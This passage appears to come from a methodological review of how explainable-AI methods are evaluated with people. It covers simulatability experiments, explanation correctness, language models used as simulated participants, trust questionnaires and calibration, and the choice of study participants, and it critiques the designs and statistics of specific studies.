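Suppose a dermatologist studies 20 photographs with the model's diagnoses, then predicts the model's diagnoses for 20 new photographs and gets 11 right (55%). The researchers then add heat maps to the first 20 photographs. The dermatologist studies the heat maps, predicts the model's diagnoses for the new photographs again, and gets 14 right (70%). The simulatability gain is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points.

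The choice of new photographs limits how much an explanation can improve people's predictions of the model's answers. If the model is right on 18 of 20 photographs, a dermatologist who diagnoses every spot correctly and assumes the model will agree scores 90%, so an explanation can add at most 10 points. If the researchers choose ten photographs that the model gets right and ten that it gets wrong, the same strategy scores only 50%.

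The explanation must also not give away the answer. Suppose the dermatologist has to predict the model's diagnosis for a photograph shown with the explanation "The irregular border suggests melanoma." The dermatologist can copy the answer and score 100% without learning anything about the model. Numerical explanations can leak the answer too, since LIME's output usually includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them.

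Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another, as in the example above. In a counterfactual test, the explanation covers the original case and people predict the output for an altered one, but they could still do well by assuming that the output never changes. Hase and Bansal therefore chose alterations that left the output unchanged half of the time.

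### Five explanation methods tested in 2020

Hase and Bansal used these precautions to test five methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The methods were:

- LIME
- Anchor, which lists words or values that make the prediction very likely whenever they are present
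- Prototype, which shows the most similar of a set of typical examples
- Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the prediction changes
- Composite, which combines the other four.

Students made their predictions first without explanations and then with them, giving 2,166 responses in total. The table splits the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

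| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Gain with LIME | +1.0 points | +11.3 points | +5.7 points | +5.3 points |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

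Only two of the 20 gains were statistically significant, LIME's on the income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype's in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed useful gains. In the forward test, students also had to recall 16 examples from memory, which some found hard.

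Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students had also seen the examples and test questions before, so practice may have helped. Practice probably doesn't explain all of the gain with LIME on the income records, because students using other methods had the same practice and gained less.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The original review called the film "bittersweet", and the network classified it as positive. The altered version said "teary" instead and had two other changes, and the network classified it as negative. Anchor explained the positive classification with only the word "bittersweet". Students could use this to predict the network's output when the word was present, but not when it was absent. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for the altered review were right after students had seen the explanations.

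### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In the apartment experiments described earlier, people found the two-feature model with visible weights the easiest to predict, but those who saw a model's weights were often worse at correcting its mistakes. The later experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues help explain why.

In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Their guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price, and seeing this lower number may have helped them correct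 the model's error, even though it came from misunderstanding the model.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they were introduced to the model, then revised their estimates. People who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't. In the fourth, 800 people did the task without guessing the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting its mistakes. Guessing the prediction therefore can't fully explain the disadvantage, and information overload probably contributed.

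Knowing how a model works may also lead people to copy it. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the two-feature model's weights gave estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did, even before they saw its prediction for each apartment. The researchers suspect that these participants had absorbed the weights from earlier examples. Asking people to predict a model's output can affect the decisions they make next, so testing understanding after the decisions, or on different people, is safer.

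### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers often choose explanation methods by their faithfulness scores, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found no clear link between these scores and how well people could predict a model's behavior, but the methods it compared also differed in appearance and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only how correct the explanation was.

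In one study, 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random line with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 15% of its length. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so people needed a heat map to know where to look. The heat map covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, and each person saw only one level of correctness. The heat map never showed the class itself, so people still had to see whether the highlighted part went up or down.

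Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought it used.

| Share of the true region highlighted | Average prediction accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

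Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% correct heat maps than with fully correct ones (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, but it could also be a drop of as much as 14.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold. A simpler explanation is that people shown the 70% correct heat maps were already scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

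The averages don't show how sharply people's scores were split. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others did little better than guessing. At the two lowest levels of correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heat maps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them. Some people seem to have considered only the heat map. When asked about the pattern, 23 of the 200 described the highlighting but not the curve beneath it.

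Predicting the AI's answers and describing its rule also turned out to be different skills. Of the 23 people who predicted the AI well with fully correct heat maps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. With 85% correct heat maps, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of the answers. Some of the mismatch may arise because curves are hard to describe in words, or because short answers are hard to mark. Still, the two tests would have led a researcher to different conclusions about many of the participants.

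Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment measures how much worse people do with a less correct explanation, but it can't measure simulatability gain. The simulated AI was also always right. With a real model, a heat map could correctly show what the model relied on even if that was irrelevant to the task, such as surgical ink.

### Single values and ranges in counterfactual explanations

Most counterfactual explanations give a single altered case. For a house, one might read, "The AI would have predicted €50,000 less if the living area were 105 square metres and the garden 40." An interval counterfactual gives ranges instead, such as a living area of 100 to 110 square metres and a garden of 35 to 45. Supporters hope the ranges will give people a broader idea of how the model behaves.

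Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two in an experiment with 236 online workers, who estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model that used ten features. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Everyone did three tasks in the same order:

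- For 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction, with any explanation, and estimated the true price.
- For another 20, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the right answers and any explanation.
- For the last 30, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own.

In the first task, people with interval counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than people with no explanation. The other two groups were not significantly more accurate, although the group with single-value counterfactuals came close (p = 0.079). In the third task, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than people with no explanation, but the difference was not significant when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

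Röber and colleagues treat accuracy in the first task as a sign of understanding and conclude that intervals are better than the other explanations. The second task tests understanding much more directly, and no group was significantly better than any other at predicting the AI. The interval group could have done better in the first task by staying closer to the AI's prediction, since the AI generally made smaller errors than people who relied on their own judgment.

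Only the group shown intervals did better than the control group, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the results don't show that intervals are better than single values. Detecting a difference between them would require more participants or a larger effect.

### Using language models as participants

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead of people to predict the model's outputs, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two ways these automated tests can go wrong.

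Researchers asked small language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, for example one that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Each classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. The language models were told the task and the names of the categories but saw none of the classifiers' predictions. They still matched the classifiers more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifiers' errors on those datasets.

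Adding explanations made little difference, and sometimes their content made none. In one comparison, one method's main clue to the "dentist" category was that words like "scholarship" and "professor" counted against it. Another method gave the more sensible clue that words like "teeth" and "dentistry" counted for it. Both methods scored 71.2% on average.

Earlier researchers had tried to stop language models from solving the task themselves by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. They made up an explanation that only linked each label to its real name, such as "Class 0" to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat all the genuine explanation methods of the same type. They recommend including an explanation like this as a baseline,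 testing on more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the language model can't easily solve. The language models they used had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped people and language-model judges predict its answer to an altered question. Both groups predicted better with the explanations, partly because they were less inclined to assume the model would repeat its original answer. But the size of the gain depended on who was predicting and how the researchers altered the questions, so gains from different experiments are hard to compare.

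### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is even easier, but their answers don't reliably show what they can do. In the experiment with curves, 59% of people with fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people whose heat maps were 70% correct and 37% of those whose heat maps were 55% correct, although nearly everyone in those two groups was predicting at close to chance. Earlier research that Baer and colleagues review also found that people often feel they understand more than they can demonstrate.

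Self-ratings were somewhat informative when the heat maps were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 between ratings and accuracy. When the heat maps were less correct, most of the correlations were close to zero. This is a serious problem for using ratings to judge the quality of an explanation, because they seem to be informative only when the explanation is correct.

Hase and Bansal had students rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Students who gave higher ratings were not reliably better at predicting the model's output. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve students' predictions.

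*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) relied entirely on ratings. Its 128 participants saw seven graphics of the kind that explanation software produces, such as SHAP plots and heat maps, for uses including credit risk and factory inspection. They saw each graphic twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. The version with text therefore relied partly on a second AI, which might misread the graphic.

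With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Agreement with a statement about trusting the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant. An earlier study with 63 people and an older model had similar results.

The experiment had no comprehension test, so it can't show whether anyone understood the models better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could either improve understanding or create an illusion of it. They cite a 2021 paper by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues on the "illusion of explanatory depth", which is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

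The study also had no placebic text, so any fluent paragraph might have raised the ratings. Some of the texts also advertised the technology. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where it could, and its text about a heat map of a circuit board included the claim that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Readers learn from this that heat maps are useful, but not how the model finds a defect. Perceived understanding also rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points.

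Truss and colleagues calculate that the rise in perceived understanding could account for nearly all of the rise in trust. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so a better overall impression of the system could have raised both. The researchers accept that the calculation can't establish a cause, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. They could have tested comprehension of the credit-risk graphic, for instance, by describing two new applicants and asking which one the model would rate as riskier.

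## Measuring trust

Higher trust is a benefit of explanations only if people trusted the system too little before, though developers often count any increase as a benefit. Truss and colleagues, for example, found higher trust ratings, but the ratings couldn't show whether the systems deserved more trust. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often a system is right. A good explanation of an unreliable model should therefore lower people's trust in the model.

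People may also need to trust the same system more for some uses than for others. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that estimates which of four treatments a patient needs. The psychologists were willing to rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if it also flagged any risk of suicide. Explanations that resembled their own clinical reasoning helped them trust the model, but the psychologists also wanted continuing data on its performance. That is sensible, because a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how often a model is right.

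Clinicians' average trust in AI can look appropriate even when individual clinicians' trust is not. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than junior ones, who had more to gain from it. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to trust. Explanations often raised trust in effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should for trust to be calibrated, but they sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

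### Trust questionnaires

One of the most widely used questionnaires comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable".

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018) has 19 statements in six groups. Only two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", are about trust in the system itself. The others cover the system's competence, how understandable and predictable it is, how familiar it is, its developers' intentions, and the person's general willingness to trust machines. Researchers who test explanations should score these groups separately. If they average all 19 statements, an explanation that makes the system seem easier to understand will raise the "trust"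 score even if nobody trusts the system more.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides one set of statements about trust and another about satisfaction with the explanation. For satisfaction, people rate whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and helps them judge when to trust the system. Measuring the two separately is useful because people may be very satisfied with an explanation that shows them the system is untrustworthy.

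To validate a questionnaire, researchers check that related statements get similar answers and that scores differ between systems that deserve different amounts of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested Jian's and Hoffman's trust scales this way in an online experiment with 1,485 people, who saw trustworthy or untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot. The results supported Hoffman's scale and suggested improvements to Jian's. They also indicated that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, so a person can feel both towards the same system.

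Validation tests of a trust questionnaire apply only to the wording that people saw, and medical researchers often change that wording. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians rated whether a system had characteristics that "could be harmful to my clinical decision-making". The medical wording is more relevant to doctors, but it needs its own validation.

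Many researchers write their own questions, and some are leading. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists examples such as "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions" and "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". Both invite people to confirm what the researchers hope to find, and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. The second also combines two claims, so a doctor who trusts the system because of its track record can't answer it properly, since disagreeing would look like distrust.

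A further disadvantage of asking people how an explanation affected their trust is that a group shown only predictions can't answer. Researchers then have to take participants' word for the explanation's effect. Both groups can answer another question in the same review, "What is your trust level in this AI model", so researchers can compare their answers.

None of these questions has a correct answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) includes one that does: "How accurate do you think this AI was (in %)?" If the AI was right on 70% of cases and people say 85%, they have overestimated it by 15 points. Believing a system is accurate is not quite the same as trusting it, because a doctor might think a model is 90% accurate and still not want to use it to diagnose cancer. But comparing people's answers with the AI's actual accuracy shows whether they have a realistic idea of its reliability, which a rating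 of 4 out of 5 can't show.

### When attitudes and behaviour differ

Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on an AI. This is a substantial correlation, about 0.5, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

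*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives some reasons for the gap. People may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without checking whether it is right. Others may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. The review also criticises researchers for using "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably, although trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour.

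It is hard to say how common this confusion is, because the review excluded studies with no behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, which are the ones most likely to have made it. The review started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies, all of which measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar. Twenty also collected subjective ratings, most often of people's confidence in their decisions. Five used a trust-in-automation questionnaire and four used another measure of perceived trust. Collecting both kinds of data is good practice as long as researchers don't substitute one for the other.

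An experiment on hospital staff schedules shows how far opinions and behaviour can diverge. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype on 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. The software forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent, then suggests changes to a draft schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, and the researchers balanced the order. The explanations were a few words long, for example "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud.

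| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Eleven participants described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet acceptance and confidence hardly changed, and scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. The researchers could have concluded from interviews alone that explanations would increase use of the advice.

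Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations worked like placebic ones, reassuring people who then checked the schedule less. The eye-tracking data fit this account but don't establish it, because the explanations added text to the part of the screen with the suggestions, and people would have looked there longer just to read it. The researchers also didn't classify the suggestions as good or bad, so nobody knows whether people should have accepted more or fewer. With 16 participants, three of whom missed the explanations, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

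The questionnaire results were more favorable. Trust correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of how well the system explained itself, which Rollwagen and colleagues call the strongest predictor of trust. But a good overall impression of the software could have raised both scores, as in the study by Truss and colleagues. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.27 as significant, which it would not be with 16 participants, so the calculation seems to have treated each person's five sets of answers as if they came from different people. The comparison of trust with and without explanations is better evidence, and it showed no significant difference.

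Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration either. In another part of the experiment, people read forecasts with or without a shaded band showing the range of likely values. Their average confidence was 3.94 out of 7 with the band and 5.00 without it. Many people misread the band, so their lower confidence may not have been healthy caution. When the researchers asked which day was the most uncertain, people often chose the day when the band was highest rather than widest. A short note on how to read the band did not solve the problem.

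### Ratings of hypothetical systems

In many studies, participants rate their trust in a system they have only read about. Researchers can vary the description, for instance by adding an explanation or raising the stated accuracy, and see which change raises trust more.

The answer depends on how large each change is. Going from no explanation to a full one may feel like a bigger change than going from 85% accuracy to 90%, for example. People who only read a description can imagine an ideal explanation, whereas real users have to spend time on one that may be confusing or wrong. Accuracy probably matters more in real use than in a description, because users see the mistakes. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites earlier findings that trust falls quickly after an automated system makes errors and is hard to restore fully.

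In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez asked 41 healthcare professionals what would make them trust AI. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability, though they still wanted explanations. Such rankings may not predict how clinicians would rate a particular system, because people may put validation first when ranking a list but respond more strongly to explainability when reading a description of a system.

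In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each rated one of three AI systems based on a description. They rated the triage system less explainable than the other two (3.92 against 4.47 and 4.54), but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between the systems. The study could reliably detect only large differences, so it may have missed a smaller effect of explainability on trust.

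A written scenario can also leave out information that would change people's judgments. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which reports two experiments, acknowledges that its scenarios did not state what the AI recommended or whether the doctor had reached the same conclusion. In real consultations, whether the doctor and the AI agree affects patients' trust.

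Ratings of hypothetical systems are therefore weak evidence of how clinicians would act on a recommendation about a patient. They may be better evidence of whether clinicians would agree to try a system or a hospital committee would buy it, since people often make those decisions from a description.

### More detailed explanations in breast cancer diagnosis

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured trust while clinicians used a working system. The 28 participants included 17 radiologists and five oncologists. They classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, ten images at a time. They did the first ten alone. For the next ten they saw an AI's diagnosis, and each later set added more information:

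- the AI's probability for each of the three diagnoses
- the location of the suspected tumour
- separate markings for areas where the AI was more and less confident of the location.

The AI was 81% accurate overall. For each image, participants rated how much they agreed with the AI and how much they trusted it. If they disagreed, they entered their own diagnosis. After each set, they answered further questions, including two about workload. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) analysed the workload answers in a second paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, on what appear to be the same 28 people.

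The first row of the table gives the scores with the diagnosis alone, and the other rows give the differences from those scores. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. Trust, mental demand and stress are on five-point scales.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Trust | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Probabilities added | +0.5 points | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
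| Tumour location added | −7.3* | +0.06 | −0.18 | +0.39* |
| Confidence areas added | −6.8* | −0.15 | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four AI versions they tested was the best. Clinicians were more accurate with any version than without the AI, but less accurate with the two most detailed versions than with the diagnosis alone. Trust did not change significantly, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this drop in accuracy. Clinicians also took about 50% longer per image with the most detailed version and found it harder to understand than the diagnosis alone.

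Everyone saw the versions in the same order, which weakens that conclusion because people could have been tired or bored by the time they reached the detailed explanations. Each version also came with only ten images, and a drop of 7 points is less than one image in ten. One unusually difficult image, or one extra mistake by the AI, could account for it. A better design would have varied the order and rotated the images between versions.

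The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. The paper gives the question as "How much do you trust the AI system?", but its screenshot shows a question about trust in the AI's suggestion. The ratings correlated with agreement at 0.85, which suggests that clinicians were mostly reporting whether they thought a particular diagnosis was right. Rezaeian and colleagues also found that trust was 0.75 to 0.94 points higher during the experiment than before it. But the earlier question was about AI in oncology or radiology in general, so the increase may only mean that people trusted this system more than AI in those fields.

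The second paper compares images where the AI's top probability was at least 90% with images where it was lower. According to the abstract, trust rose substantially when the AI's confidence was high. In the results, that rise was only 0.10 points and not significant (p = 0.169), but trust fell significantly, by 0.16 points, when the AI's confidence was low (p = 0.023). Lower trust in less certain predictions is a small sign of calibration, if those predictions were wrong more often.

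The paper's claim that high AI confidence led to over-reliance is doubtful. It reports a significant drop in accuracy of 1.5 points for high-confidence images (p = 0.020) and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low-confidence images (p = 0.675). These two p-values look swapped. If so, accuracy fell when the AI was unsure, probably because those images were harder, and there is no sign of over-reliance on confident predictions.

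### Testing whether trust follows reliability

None of these experiments deliberately varied how reliable the AI was, so none could test calibration directly. A direct test needs at least two versions of the system, for example one that is right on 90% of cases and one that is right on 60%. The less reliable version should be a weaker model. If researchers instead change some of a good model's answers, the explanations will no longer describe how the system reached those answers.

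The researcher randomly assigns participants to see predictions alone or predictions with explanations, and doesn't tell them how accurate either version is. After every ten cases, participants estimate how many of the next ten the AI will get right and answer a few validated questions about trust. The software records whether they follow the AI's advice, so the researcher can check whether behaviour changes along with attitudes.

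In an invented example, two kinds of explanation produce these estimates of the AI's accuracy:

| | AI right on 90% | AI right on 60% | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 points |
| Explanation A | 88% | 78% | 83% | 10 points |
| Explanation B | 87% | 63% | 75% | 3 points |

Explanation A raises people's estimates by 8 points for both models. This makes their estimates more accurate for the more reliable model but too high for the less reliable one, so their average error stays the same. Explanation B leaves the average estimate unchanged but helps people tell the two models apart. With B, their estimates for the two models differ by 24 points, compared with 10 without explanations and a true difference of 30. Testing only the more reliable model would have made A and B look almost equally good, and measuring only average trust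 would have made A look better.

The main statistical test is whether explanations widen the gap in trust between the reliable and unreliable versions of the model. Researchers can run the same test within each version by comparing trust in right and wrong predictions. An explanation may help people recognise a bad model without helping them recognise an individual mistake.

If the same people use both versions, half should start with the reliable one and half with the unreliable one. Trust recovers slowly after errors, so people who start with the unreliable version may remain suspicious of the reliable one. Researchers interested in first impressions can avoid this by giving each person only one version.

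Researchers have to decide whether to tell participants the right answer after each case. With immediate feedback, participants can learn the AI's reliability by counting its mistakes, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Without feedback, they have to judge the AI from their own knowledge and from the explanations. The choice should match how soon users would learn the outcome in practice. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, while a ward manager finds out within a day whether a shift had enough staff.

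Measuring trust repeatedly is practical even with busy professionals. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians answered three questions about trust for each of 21 written cases. This gave 1,428 measurements of trust, enough to follow how each person's trust changed from case to case. The analysis has to account for the fact that these measurements come from only 68 people.

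## Choosing participants and how many are needed

Most experiments on explanations test people who would never use the system, because radiologists are scarcer and more expensive than online workers. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 69% tested only lay people and 6% tested only domain experts such as clinicians or lawyers. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies and concluded that in most, the participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real users and real work. Most also lacked a baseline comparison, placebo explanations or a discussion of limitations.

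### When other people can stand in for the users

Online workers are suitable participants when the intended users are members of the public, such as people checking a mole with a phone app. For other systems, results from online workers apply to the intended users only if both groups would use the explanation in the same way.

The most common obstacle to using lay participants in place of experts is their lack of task knowledge. A box around the edge of a lung prompts a radiologist to look for a collapsed lung, but an online worker wouldn't know what to look for. Expertise may also change which explanation format works best. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, written explanations brought the largest average gain for lay people and the smallest for physicians.

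Stakes and pay also affect how participants behave. An online worker on a fixed fee does best by finishing quickly, which accepting the AI's answer makes easy. A bonus for accuracy helps, especially if it penalises a missed disease more than a false alarm, as a clinic would. A bonus can't reproduce the fear of harming a patient, but clinicians in an experiment don't face that either. Time pressure is easier to imitate. If users will have 30 seconds per case, participants should have the same limit, because an explanation that helps someone with unlimited time may go unread on a busy ward.

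Substitute participants are most useful early on, for finding out whether people can read a display at all. A 2023 AIhub post describes how researchers first tested explanations with fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their daily work. For their next project, on matching papers to peer reviewers, the researchers began with substitutes and a simplified task.

Students in the relevant field are an imperfect substitute for experienced staff. In *Describe or Direct?*, medical imaging students solved staff rostering problems with an AI's help and strongly preferred explanations that gave instructions over ones that described the problem. The paper calls for tests with experienced clinical staff, who might want the description because they have information about their colleagues that the software lacks.

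*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis, using objective measures as well as self-ratings. Few studies do all of this. Peters and Carman classed 152 studies as testing only lay people, but 70% of these gave no indication that researchers had asked about participants' technical background, so some participants may have been programmers who already knew how to read a heat map.

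### Radiologists and other physicians

Doctors in one specialty can also be poor substitutes for those in another. Emergency physicians and internists often read chest radiographs at night, when no radiologist is available, but they have much less training in it than radiologists. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 132 radiologists and a combined 88 emergency physicians and internists, all practising in the United States.

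Each physician read eight chest radiographs, each with a short clinical history, and then saw advice from "ChestAId", a fictitious AI that the researchers told participants performed about as well as experts. Radiologists had written the advice, which was right on six of each physician's cases and wrong on two. Physicians could accept, edit or reject the advice.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive either local or global explanations. Local explanations were boxes around the areas of the radiograph that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Global explanations showed a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's radiograph, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Both came with a confidence level between 65% and 94%.

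| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right (p < 0.001). When the advice was wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The type of explanation did not significantly affect physicians' confidence or how useful they found the advice, so a survey would have missed the effect on accuracy.

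Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", which is how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could increase over-reliance. But even a careful physician might need less time with boxes, because a box sits on the image they are already reading, while an example is a second image to study.

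The data are too imprecise to show whether faster agreement led to more mistakes. The paper gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the 23.6%, but with 191 diagnoses it should be about 3.1. The researchers seem to have used all 1,735 diagnoses in the experiment as the sample size. With the larger standard error, accuracy when the advice was wrong could be anywhere from about 11 points lower to 6 points higher with boxes. The p-values come from separate regression models, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

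Results differed by expertise. With correct advice, boxes clearly outperformed examples for non-radiologists only when the AI's confidence was high, and for radiologists only when it was low. A direct test of this pattern was just significant (p = 0.04). Radiologists were also better at recognising poor advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points more useful.

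Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so it can compare the two formats but can't show whether either is better than no explanation. An earlier study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), compared advice with and without an explanation among 106 radiologists and 117 internists and emergency physicians. Each physician saw eight X-rays with written advice, and four of these also had arrows pointing to the relevant area. Some physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The analysis left out two cases, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to point at, and the other because of a technical fault.

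Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). However, the advice was always right, so physicians counted as accurate whenever they agreed with it, and an explanation that persuaded them to accept any advice would have produced a perfect score. The regression results also imply that arrows multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to a radiologist, but by only about 1.3 when it was attributed to AI. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.139), but it doesn't strengthen the case for explaining AI advice in particular.

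### Who is missing

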